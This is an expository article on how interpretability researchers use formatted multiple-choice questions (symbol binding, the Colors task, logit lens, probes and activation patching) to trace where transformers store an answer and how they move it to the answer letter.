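# Multiple-choice questions as a probe of how transformers store and move an answer across layers

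## The question format and the tools for looking inside a model

In formatted multiple choice, the prompt lists several labelled options and the language model must output only the label of the right one. Many standard tests of language models use this format because a grader only has to check a single letter. The format has also become a test case in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which internal parts of a network produce a given output. The answer is one letter that always appears in the same place, but the model needs more than one step to produce it. Researchers can therefore study where the answer is inside the model at each stage, and how it gets from the list of options to the place where the letter appears.

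### One prompt, two tasks

The prompt below follows the pattern of the Colors task, an artificial question set that *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduced for this kind of study.

```
Question: This ribbon is green. What color is this ribbon?
(A) red
(B) green
(C) white
(D) brown
Answer: (
```

The right output is B. Researchers usually score the model by comparing the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and taking the most probable letter as its answer, so random guessing scores 25%. The prompt ends with an open bracket, a format Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* so that the prediction would fall on one token for each letter instead of spreading over several near-identical ones.

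The model first has to find the option that fits, which is trivial here because the question states the colour. Then it has to output the symbol printed beside that option, even though "green" would be the more natural reply. Linking an option's text to its symbol is called symbol binding, and a model can be bad at it even when it knows something about the subject. Lieberum and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a family of models from Google DeepMind, on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The 7-billion-parameter version got 32% when scored on the text of the answers and 26% when scored on the letters. The 70-billion version got 65% and 68%. The small model's gap is only six points, but 26% is about chance, and they took it as a sign that the small model had some of the knowledge but couldn't handle the symbols.

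### From tokens to a letter

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, which is one reason to prefer short colour words. The line break after "green" is also a token. A token that ends an option in this way is called the option boundary.

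Every token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

```
x(after layer l) = x(before layer l) + attention output + MLP output
```

The running total at one token is that token's residual stream. In this equation, a layer can only add to the old vector, though what it adds can cancel an earlier addition. Models vary in size. The Olmo model that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied most closely has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, while Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or over five thousand heads in total.

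An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the final token, the open bracket, the head computes a query vector from the bracket's residual stream, and a key vector and a value vector from each token it can read. The dot product of the query with each key, normalised across all the keys, gives that token's weight. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the bracket's residual stream. So if the query matches only the key at the letter "B", the bracket receives whatever information about "B" is in that token's value vector.

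The other part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each token without access to any other token. In the Olmo model, the MLP has about twice as many parameters per layer as the attention heads (135 million against 67 million), but it can't move information between tokens. Attention heads must therefore have moved any information about the options that the final token contains.

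All heads work under a restriction called the causal mask, which lets a token read only from itself and earlier tokens. In the ribbon prompt, the word "green" comes after its label B, so no layer can bring "green" into the residual stream at "B". The label of the right option therefore cannot carry a mark that its own option is right. But "green" can read the "B" before it, and the label C can hold a record that the option before it fitted. At the label D, however, the model has already processed three of the four options, so, as Lieberum and colleagues note, this label could in principle contain the whole answer by elimination. The line break after the last option, and everything that follows it, can read the complete list.

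After the last layer the model turns the residual state at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Wiegreffe and colleagues write the step as

```
scores = W_U · LN(h)
```

where h is that final residual state, LN is a normalisation that rescales the vector, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The score of "B", its logit, is the dot product of B's row with the rescaled state. A further function, the softmax, converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

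Because h is the sum of everything the layers have added, the logit of "B" is also a sum if we treat the rescaling factor as fixed. Each head and each MLP has its own term, which is its direct contribution to the logit. Treating the factor as fixed is reasonable for most components, but less reliable for large changes to the last few layers, which contribute most of the vector's length.

Adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers mostly work with the logit difference, the logit of one answer symbol minus that of another. A component that raises the logits of all four letters equally doesn't change this difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives, partly because the same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. A component that adds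 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending only on the starting probability.

### Reading internal states

The output formula applies to the last layer, but nothing stops a researcher from applying it earlier:

```
scores at layer l = W_U · LN(h after layer l)
```

This is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. On the ribbon prompt, one would run the model once, take the final token's state after each layer, and plot the projected logits of A, B, C and D against depth. At some layer, B's logit rises clearly above the others. The idea, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains, is that each layer refines a provisional guess at the next token, so the intermediate guesses should be readable in the same way as the final one. The same multiplication works on the output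 of a single head or MLP.

Reading every layer in the same terms can miss information that a layer stores in another form. Suppose that at layer 15 the final token contains something equivalent to "the second option", in a form that doesn't resemble any letter. The projection shows no lead for B at that layer, although the model already has the information it needs to choose B. Wiegreffe and colleagues accept this and call negative results in early layers uninformative. Positive results also need care, because later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

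*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens systematically favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network, and that it has trouble producing usable predictions for several models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M. So if A leads in a model's middle layers, the lead may reflect the lens's bias more than the model's answer.

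A linear probe drops the requirement that the state resemble an output. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on internal states to predict some property:

```
prediction = σ(w · r + b)
```

Here r is the residual state at a chosen token and layer, w and b are the probe's learned parameters, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, placed such probes at the option boundaries and trained them to predict whether the model would select the option it had just read. In the ribbon prompt, the correct output is yes for the state at the line break after "green" and no for the state at the line break after "white".

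A probe trained on colour questions could succeed just by detecting that an option repeats a word from the question, which is true of "green" but not of the distractors. Wong and colleagues reduced that risk by training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

Even a probe without this flaw shows only that a linear function can extract the information, not that any later layer uses it. Residual vectors have thousands of dimensions, and a trained classifier can pick up traces that play no part in the output. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the model may store it in a form that no linear function recovers. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish observational methods, which show what a model represents, from interventions, which show what it uses. Projection and probes are both observational, so finding out whether a state matters requires changing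 it.

### Changing internal states

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run and measures the change in output. It needs a second prompt. For the ribbon, let the counterfactual prompt be the same text with "green" and "brown" exchanged, so that green is now option D. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt, where the answer is D, and save its internal states.
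2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logits. B wins.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one state with its saved counterpart, for example the residual state of the final token after layer 20. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the logits of B and D with those from step 2.
5. Repeat for other layers, other tokens, or single heads and MLPs.

Wiegreffe and colleagues add two conditions: the model must answer both prompts correctly, and the two answers must differ.

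For the final token, the results at both ends of the network are known in advance. Before the first layer, this token is the same open bracket in both prompts, so swapping its state changes nothing. After the last layer, its state fully determines the output, so swapping it always gives D. The experiment shows where in between the output flips. The pattern is reversed at the option words. Swapping the states of both colour words before the first layer recreates the counterfactual prompt, while swapping them near the end has little effect if the final token already contains the necessary information. A sweep over layers and tokens thus shows roughly when the answer leaves the option list and when it reaches the final token.

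The effect in step 4 is a total effect. It includes everything that later components do in response to the patch. To isolate the direct effect, one changes only what a component sends to a particular target and leaves its other connections alone. This is easy to do in a transformer because the input to every component is a sum. Where A is the component in question and x the input of its target, Lieberum and colleagues replace x with

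```
x − A(original) + A(counterfactual)
```

and every other reader of A still receives the original value. The two effects can be far apart. Imagine an early head that brings "second option" to the final token, and a later head that uses this in its query to find the letter B. The early head may contribute almost nothing directly to the logit of B, and still a patch on it changes the answer, by way of the later head. If one only measured direct effects, one would miss it. The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, when later components compensate for a patch and a head with a large direct effect shows a small total one.

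A component can matter even if patching it alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that test whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour from patches that test whether it is necessary to maintain it. They say that neither implies the other. If two heads must both carry the new answer before D can become the top choice, patching one of them won't produce D. B will also stay on top after one head is patched if a second head is enough to keep it there. This kind of redundancy occurs in real models, where backup heads become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a measurement in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so the original head's measured effect was less than a third of its real size. Testing every combination of components would settle such cases, but there are far too many to test.

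Patching also cannot detect what the two prompts have in common. Both ribbon prompts list four colours and call for a letter, so no patch between them can locate the components that register that a letter comes next. Swapping green and brown changes both the answer's list position and its letter, so a patch that brings in D doesn't show which of the two it carried. Distinguishing them requires a different contrast between prompts.

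Results can depend heavily on how one alters the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping key words for similar ones, as in the ribbon example, with adding random noise to the vectors of those words. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", given to GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swaps.

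### Putting a number on a patch

A patch rarely flips the answer cleanly. Faithfulness expresses how far it got:

```
faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
```

The names are unlucky, since neither ribbon prompt is damaged. "Clean" refers to the run that supplies the state, here the counterfactual prompt with answer D, and "corrupted" to the run that receives it, before any patch. (Wong and colleagues use "counterfactual" for the receiving prompt instead. The arithmetic is the same.) With invented logits for the ribbon:

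| Run | Logit of D | Logit of B | Difference D − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted (original prompt) | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Clean (counterfactual prompt) | 16 | 10 | +6 |
| Patched | 14.5 | 11 | +3.5 |

On the logit difference, faithfulness is (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch covered three quarters of the distance from "B" to "D". A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the clean result. Wong and colleagues apply the formula to the logit of the clean answer alone, which here gives the same patch a score of (14.5 − 11) / (16 − 11) = 0.70, which is also valid.

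A more serious problem is that a patch can score above zero on faithfulness without transferring anything. If it merely damages the model so that all four letters have equal logits, the difference D − B is 0 and faithfulness is 4 / 10 = 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive and advise checking the individual logits behind any difference.

Researchers use the same word when they test a circuit, meaning a selected set of components that supposedly does the job alone. They keep the circuit, replace the signals from everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes a colour task of this type, define it as

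```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))
```

with m a logit difference and "nothing" the model with all its components replaced. They point out that the literature has used the term for two separate aims: finding the parts that help performance, and finding all the parts that affect it, including those that hurt.

A circuit that omits the model's harmful parts can outscore the whole model, so *faithfulness* can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), on how models read ambiguous sentences, reports a circuit with a value of 3.48. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small and reasonable-looking changes in the procedure often shift the score considerably. A 0.8 from one study and a 0.6 from another therefore can't be ranked unless both used the same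 measure, prompts and kind of replacement.

Faithfulness scores can also misrank circuits within a single study. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automatic search methods, checking which circuit in each pair better reproduced the model's own answers on fresh prompts. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They argue that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so the score partly reflects how well the circuit works under the replacement. None of their four tasks with ordinary language models was multiple choice, so how often this happens with answer letters is unknown.

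## Why researchers build artificial questions

A model that outputs the wrong letter on an exam question may not know the answer. It may also have settled on the right option and then failed to bind that option to its symbol. Accuracy on an ordinary test set mixes the two, and a rough calculation shows how badly. Let k be the share of questions on which the model settles on the right option, and b the share on which it outputs the letter of whichever option it settled on. Suppose also that a binding failure produces one of the other three letters at random. Then

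```
accuracy = k·b + (1 − k)·(1 − b)/3
```

A model with full knowledge but mediocre binding (k = 1, b = 0.5) scores 50%, as does a model with half the knowledge and perfect binding (k = 0.5, b = 1). If the letter has nothing to do with the option (b = 0.25), accuracy is 25% for every value of k, so we can't infer k from a score at chance. Real errors are less regular than this, but researchers can isolate binding by writing questions so easy that k is 1. Accuracy then measures only b.

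### Where the term comes from

The term symbol binding comes from Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, which later papers often cite as Robinson and Wingate (2023). At the time, most researchers tested language models by cloze prompting. They gave the model the question without any options and compared the probabilities it assigned to each candidate answer as a continuation. One problem is that odd wording lowers an answer's probability even when the answer is right. For example, the unusual English of a line from *Macbeth* makes it improbable even when the question asks for that line. Robinson and colleagues argued for listing the options with letters instead, which only works if the model can link each letter to its option.

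They defined this ability by behaviour: a model has it if its choice stays the same when the options change places. GPT-3 failed on a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans. It chose A when A was pizza, and it still chose A after pizza and French beans had traded places. To compare models, they asked each question in every possible order and computed what they call the proportion of plurality agreement (PPA):

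```
PPA = (orderings that give the most frequent answer text) / (all orderings)
```

Four options have 24 orderings. A model that always outputs A picks each option in 6 of them, which gives a PPA of 25%, the lowest possible value. Random guessing would score around 35%, because one option always comes out ahead by luck. On 100 school science questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25%, which looks more like always choosing the same letter than like guessing at random. Two models derived from GPT-3, the code model Codex and the largest InstructGPT, did best, and GPT-3 scored about half as high.

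With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 57.4% on OpenBookQA under the best version of cloze scoring and 41.4% by letter. Codex, which started from GPT-3's weights, got 65.6% by cloze scoring and 83.0% by letter. The gap between the models was about 8 points by cloze scoring and 42 by letter, so anyone who looked only at the letter scores would have concluded that GPT-3 knew far less science. Robinson and colleagues suspected that training on code helps models answer by letter, since programs constantly use names and indices to refer to things. But CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, did no better than GPT-2, so training on code isn't enough by itself.

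PPA also depends on what the model knows, so it isn't a pure measure of binding either. A model that binds perfectly but doesn't know the answer might break ties by choosing whichever option comes first, which would give it a low PPA. Later work uses "binding" more narrowly, for the step from option to symbol, and often treats weakness in that step as the cause of other failures. For example, in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the bias towards particular options that remains after fine-tuning to weak binding. They report that the bias shrinks when training also rewards the model for the text of the option behind each letter.

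### Early evidence from Chinchilla

The Chinchilla results on MMLU suggested the same split between knowledge and binding, but the evidence is weak. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32% by answer text, only six points more than by label, and a 1-billion-parameter model scored 27% by text and 25% by label. Text scores can also depend on how the options are written. When Robinson and colleagues scrambled the capitalization of the answer options, Codex lost an average of 12.4 points when scored by answer text (cloze scoring) and only 1.3 when scored by letter. If Chinchilla's text scores are similarly sensitive, the 7-billion model's 32% may understate what it knew.

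Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that need no knowledge. One asks which option corresponds to "concent", a meaningless fragment of a word, and lists "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand". Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models' loss, the average negative log probability of the right letter, matched the loss from giving all four letters equal probability (ln 4, or about 1.39). They had learned to reply with A, B, C or D, but not to pick the right one.

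This is a better argument than the MMLU gap, because lack of knowledge can't explain the failure, but the result comes from 2022 models. Lieberum and colleagues thought binding emerged only at scale because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network. Later models support this. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers every question in an artificial colour test correctly, though it has a fourteenth of the parameters of the Chinchilla model that failed. The two tests differ, but both only require the model to find a word and give its letter.

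### The Colors task

That colour test is an extended version of the Colors task. Wiegreffe and colleagues started from an existing list of objects with typical colours and wrote the colour into each question, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" They chose the three wrong options at random from the ten colours in the set. Three items are used as worked examples in the prompt, leaving 105 for testing. Each test item appears with the right option in each of the four positions in turn, so a model that always outputs the same letter averages 25% accuracy.

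As a control, Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked the questions without options and took the model's first word as its answer. Every model they tested scored 100%, so k in the formula above is 1, and a wrong letter on the full task must come from the multiple-choice format. Because the control has no list, such an error could come from reading the list as well as from binding.

Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on Colors but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag, a set in which the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a described situation. Wiegreffe and colleagues attributed the remaining errors on those sets to the difficulty of the questions. This is plausible, but it assumes that binding a long sentence to a letter is as easy as binding the word "yellow". However, PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, was one of the few on which Codex did worse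 with letters than with cloze prompts, and Robinson and colleagues thought its unusually long options might be part of the reason.

Colors requires little beyond the ability to use the multiple-choice format, so it can show when a model acquires that ability during training. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the task on saved checkpoints of the Olmo 7B base model. Accuracy rose from near chance at 80,000 training steps to near 100% at 100,000, a jump that would have been hard to see on MMLU alone. Some checkpoints that could do the task still did poorly on the harder sets.

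The logits kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. Wiegreffe and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to the checkpoints at 100,000 and 200,000 steps and to the final one at about 652,000. At the two earlier checkpoints, the right letter ranked first among the four by a small margin, which grew substantially with further training. Accuracy doesn't measure this margin. An answer counts as correct whether the right letter leads each of the others by 0.1 logits, which gives it 27% of the probability that the four letters share, or by 5, which gives it 98%. Accuracy may also make the original jump look more sudden than it was, since a tiny change in the logits can put the right letter first. The projections start at 100,000 steps, after the jump, so they don't show whether the logits also changed abruptly.

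Even the final checkpoint separated the letters less clearly on harder questions than on Colors. When it answered a harder question correctly, the right letter's score in the last two layers was lower and more variable. A model that has mastered the format can still produce weak signals on harder questions, which gives interpretability researchers another reason to start with the easy task.

### Stored facts and word matching

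Corn really is yellow, so a model could skip the first sentence of the question, retrieve the colour from its weights and still score 100%. This hardly matters for measuring accuracy, but it matters for tracing the answer through the layers, because a researcher who finds activity at the word "corn" can't tell whether the model is reading the prompt or recalling a fact. Mueller and colleagues enlarged the set to 260 items, but the problem remained. They took the new objects from a survey whose participants agreed on a typical colour for each, though the set also has items like "A box is brown", where memory is of little use.

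In 2026, Wong and colleagues used 100 questions that ask about an object without naming it, in the form "This object is white. What color is this object?", so no stored fact can help the model answer. They argue that the model has to bind the letter to the color within the prompt, since it can't have learned in advance which letter will stand next to "white".

The new wording still allows another shortcut. Only the right option appears in the question, so a model can find it by matching the repeated word, without using the information that the question is about colour. Lieberum and colleagues' fragments have the same property. Wong and colleagues' remedy is to train their probes on science questions, but these require knowledge, which the artificial task was meant to make unnecessary.

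How much this matters depends on the claim. Anyone studying the last part of the path, from a chosen option to its letter, can live with word matching, because the model still has to find the letter. For claims about how the model evaluates the options, it's a serious problem. One could address it and keep the questions artificial by naming a distractor in the question as well:

```
Question: The ribbon is green and the button is red. What color is the ribbon?
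(A) red
(B) green
(C) white
(D) brown
Answer: (
```

A model that only looks for repeated words now has two candidates and gets 50% at best. With four objects in the question, one for each option, it would get 25%. The order of the objects would also have to vary, or the model could answer correctly by always choosing the first colour mentioned.

| Question type | Could a stored fact give the answer? | Options named in the question | Best score by word matching |
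|---|---|---|---|
| Word fragments (Lieberum and colleagues) | No | The right one | 100% |
| Colors (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | Yes | The right one | 100% |
| "This object" (Wong and colleagues) | No | The right one | 100% |
| Two objects, as above | No | The right one and one distractor | 50% |
| Four objects | No | All four | 25% |

This design would be especially useful for patching. Changing the last word of the question from "ribbon" to "button" moves the answer from B to A without changing the colours in the question or the list of options. Each colour word appears equally often in both prompts, so repetition can't explain a difference between the two runs. If a probe at the option boundaries still distinguished green from red, and its output reversed when the question changed, the model would be evaluating options as it reads them. If the probe instead marked both colours alike, the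 signal in the original task would probably be word matching.

The drawback is an extra step. The model now has to link "green" to "ribbon" within the question before it can link "green" to B, and a wrong letter could come from a failure at either step. The control from the Colors task would also help here. Researchers could ask the same question without options and keep only the items that models answer with the right word, or only the models that answer correctly.

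None of the Colors studies uses distractors of this kind. The nearest existing case is *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024), which turns a well-known sentence-completion task, indirect object identification, into two-option questions. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right answer is Mary. Both names are in the sentence, and the wrong one appears twice, so word matching doesn't help and may even mislead. But the right option is B in every item, and the models, all from the GPT-2 family, mostly fail them. The items therefore can't show how a named distractor affects a working answer path.

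### GPT-2 and the letter A

Li and Gao studied how binding fails. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on five question sets with two to five options each, and kept only test items whose right answer was not A. GPT-2 Large still answered A on 97.6% to 100% of these items, depending on the set. GPT-2 Small did so on 32.1% to 63.0%, and GPT-2 XL on 17.0% of logic puzzles and up to 98.0% of items in a task about comparing years. The preference also appeared with questions made of random characters or random words, so it doesn't depend on content.

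GPT-2 handles some of these tasks well as ordinary sentences, so lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. Mueller and colleagues measured 92% for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification in its original form and 6% on their colour questions. It can score below 25% because they let the model output any token. The small Chinchilla models failed differently, spreading their probability evenly over the four letters.

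To find the source of the preference, Li and Gao looked inside the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

```
MLP output = k₁·v₁ + k₂·v₂ + k₃·v₃ + ...
```

The weights k depend on the prompt, while the vectors v are part of the trained model. Li and Gao call the vectors v value vectors, but they are different from the values in an attention head. They used vocabulary projection at the final token to search the MLPs that favoured A most, which were all in the later part of the network. They looked for strongly active vectors that raised A well above the correct letter. In GPT-2 Large, one vector in layer 34 met this condition on all five sets. Its top tokens include "A" and "An".

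The top tokens suggest a mundane explanation for the bias. For one of the vectors in GPT-2 Small they are "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It", and for the one in GPT-2 Medium they include "a", "an" and "another". These words often begin a sentence or a noun phrase, and "A" is the only one that is also an answer symbol. GPT-2 may be starting a sentence after "Answer:" instead of giving a label. Li and Gao interpret the vectors as stored bias and note that most of the tokens are common function words, which fits either explanation.

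They then edited a single vector in each model:

```
new v = v − 1·W_U[A] + 8·W_U[B/C/D/E]
```

W_U[A] is the row of the unembedding matrix for "A", so the edit removes some of the push towards A and adds a much larger push towards other letters. The preference for A dropped sharply. With the edited layer-34 vector, GPT-2 Large scored 96.7% to 100% on held-out items from all five sets.

These accuracies are suspiciously high. One of the sets is ARC-Challenge, hard school science questions on which Codex, a far larger model, got 86.1% in Robinson and colleagues' tests. GPT-2 Large can't have outdone it just by losing a preference for A. Elsewhere in the paper, "B/C/D/E" stands for the letter of the right choice. If it means the same in the edit, the edit gave the model the answer. If it means all the letters together, the edit favours every alternative to A, on a test where A is never right.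 In either case, the accuracies don't show that binding was restored. A fairer test would subtract the push towards A without adding anything, and would include items where A is correct.

A second intervention points to the MLPs as the main source. Li and Gao found attention heads that attend more to the label A than to the right label, and swapped the two attention weights. In GPT-2 Medium, this raised held-out accuracy on the two-name questions to 90.7%, but accuracy on a set of commonsense questions reached only 1.25%. In GPT-2 XL, the swap had very little effect on any question set they report. Adding one or two worked examples to the prompt instead gave average accuracies between 23% and 47%, depending on the model.

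The study does support the narrower conclusion that a small change to one layer can undo a preference that looks overwhelming in the output. Wiegreffe and colleagues offer a reason, based on the early Olmo checkpoints. If a model's logits for the letters are nearly equal, a small change is enough to alter which letter ranks first. They regard a preference for one label as only one way binding can fail, so they chose models that do the task well. Li and Gao's results also don't show whether GPT-2 prefers the letter A or the first option, because A comes first in all their lists.

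## How moved answers and swapped letters separate the steps

Because patching only picks up differences between two prompts, the choice of counterfactual prompt determines what an experiment measures.

### What the second prompt decides

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would show what determines which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

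Mueller and colleagues go further and write that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual for the sentence about Mary, John and the apple replaces one of the names with a random name, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than how it produces the right name.

In formatted multiple choice, the right answer has a content, a list position and a letter. The table below covers counterfactual prompts that change some of these. The base prompt includes the statement "This object is white" and the choices A white, B grey, C black and D brown, so the model answers A. In each row, the final token's state from the counterfactual run replaces the one in the base run. The last three columns give the output expected if this state carried only the answer's position, only its content or only its letter. If the state carried nothing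 relevant, the output would stay at A in every row.

| What changes | Counterfactual prompt | Its answer | Position | Content | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the right option | White: A black, B grey, C white, D brown | C | C | A | C |
| Letters | White: Q white, Z grey, R black, X brown | Q | A | A | Q |
| Place and letters | White: Q black, Z grey, R white, X brown | R | C | A | R |
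| Content asked for | Brown: A white, B grey, C black, D brown | D | D | D | D |
| All of these | Brown: Q white, Z grey, R brown, X black | R | C | D | R |

**Moving the right option.** Wiegreffe and colleagues mostly contrast prompts that place the right answer at different options. As with the ribbon, if patching makes the model output C, the patched state could carry either "third option" or the letter C. More examples don't help, because the third option is labeled C in every list that runs from A to D. Zhang and Nanda describe a similar ambiguity in the sentence about Mary and John. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both the right answer, from Mary to John, and the position of that answer in the sentence, so patching may trace the name or its position.

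If two prompts differ only in their answer letters, patching a state from one into the other can change the output only if that state carries the letter, because the answer's position and content are the same in both. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this by patching from a prompt with the labels A to D into one with 1 to 4. The key layer came later than when they had moved the answer, and they suggest that the earlier layer may encode position and the later one the symbol. Digits are an awkward choice of label here because "3" is also a natural way to represent third place.

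One could also change only the position, by listing C black, B grey, A white, D brown. White is now third but still has the label A, so a patched output of C would be evidence for position.

**Changing both** the order of the answers and their letters separates position from letter in a single pair of prompts. In Mueller and colleagues' version, a question about pink salmon lists gray, black, white and pink under A to D. The counterfactual lists gray, black, pink and white under E, Z, F and L. A state that carries the position should change the output from D to C, while a state that carries the letter should change it to F. But the right colour is pink in both prompts, so a state that carries "pink" leaves the output at D, as does a state that carries nothing about the answer.

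Mueller and colleagues' main scores are harder to interpret because they average this contrast with the two simpler ones. When only the letters change, the position hypothesis predicts that the output stays the same, but a state with no relevant information would also leave it the same. If the three contrasts count equally, such a state would match the position hypothesis a third of the time.

**Changing what the question asks for.** The option list is identical in both prompts, so any difference between the runs at the option tokens must come from the question. This is useful for studying how a model evaluates options. However, it can't separate the effects of content, position and letter at the final token, because all three lead to D. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a version without letters, in which the model completes "Rome is the capital of"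 or "Paris is the capital of" with a name from a list of countries. The list stays the same, so the correct country and its position in the list change together.

In another colour change, Mueller and colleagues replace "pink" with "yellow" in both the question and the right option. This changes the content of the answer but not its position or letter, so the right output is D in both prompts. Patching the final token between them would reveal little, because "yellow" isn't an option in the base prompt and the position and letter don't differ.

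### One patch with four possible outputs

The last row of the table combines the changes so that each hypothesis predicts a different letter. The two prompts are:

```
Base prompt
Question: This object is white. What color is this object?
(A) white
(B) grey
(C) black
(D) brown
Answer: (

Counterfactual prompt
Question: This object is brown. What color is this object?
(Q) white
(Z) grey
(R) brown
(X) black
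Answer: (
```

The model should answer A to the base prompt and R to the counterfactual. Suppose we save the final token's state after layer 20 of the counterfactual run and put it in the same place in the base run. The other tokens keep their base states. From layer 21 on, attention heads at the final token use the new state but still attend to the base list.

If the new state carries "third option", a later head can use it to find the third label in the base list, which is C. If it carries "brown", the head finds brown in the base list and outputs D. If an earlier layer has already retrieved the letter, the model outputs R, even though R isn't in the base prompt. If the state carries nothing relevant, the later layers answer the base question as usual and output A.

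Repeating the patch at each layer would roughly show how the information stored at the final token changes. The output must start as A and end as R, so the layers in between are the informative ones. A run of layers with the output C would suggest that the model stores a list position before it retrieves the letter, while a run with D would suggest that it stores the content instead. A direct change from A to R would suggest that the letter reaches the final token without either being stored first, or that the intermediate step happens at another token.

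*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the same kind of design for sentences about who loves what. In the base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. An answer of "jam" after the patch indicates that the state carries the second position, and "ale" that it carries the name Ann. "Pie" indicates a direct pointer to the word "pie", and "tea" means that the patch had no effect. The paper found that models combine all three kinds of information, so a multiple-choice patch may not clearly favor one letter either. Recording the logits of A, C, D and R is better than recording only the top letter.

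Even with four distinct predictions, some outputs fit more than one explanation. The output D doesn't show that the model has chosen an option, because "brown" also appears in the question and the state may only carry the colour to look for. The output C is ambiguous too. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw some models favour ordinary letters in intermediate layers even when the prompt listed unusual ones, so a provisional "C" could be the model's code for the third position.

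A similar problem affects the letter. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that their main design can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from a finished prediction of "pie", so they needed a further experiment. In the colour example, a pointer to the label R would probably fail because the base list has no R. An output of R is therefore better evidence of a finished letter, but a state that carries only the pointer might appear to have no effect. One could instead label the counterfactual list C white, D grey, B brown, A black. The letter hypothesis then predicts B, which is in the base prompt, while position still predicts C and content D. A pointer to B could now work, but it would produce the same output as a finished letter.

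### Averaging over positions

Wiegreffe and colleagues put the right option in each of the four positions, so a model that always answers A scores only 25%. They did this with three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4), which makes 12 prompts per item. To compare models, they plotted each model's average on its worst label set, so good results with familiar letters couldn't make up for a failure with Q, Z, R and X.

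Averaging also helps with patching. If a model leans towards A, a patch that should change C to A may succeed more easily than one that should change A to C, so testing only one direction would distort the results. Wiegreffe and colleagues report largely similar patterns in both directions and for different answer positions.

Averaging over answer positions doesn't distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a letter, though. A model that always picks the first option also scores 25%, and with the labels in their usual order, its outputs are identical to those of a model that always answers A. Only changing which letter goes with which position can distinguish the two models.

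### Keeping only correct answers

Researchers usually discard a pair of prompts unless the model answers both correctly. The worked example shows why. Suppose the model wrongly answered X to the counterfactual prompt, choosing "black", the fourth option. A state that carried this position would then produce D in the base run, and a state that carried "black" would produce C. Anyone who assumed the model had answered R would take D as evidence that the state carried the color and C as evidence that it carried the position.

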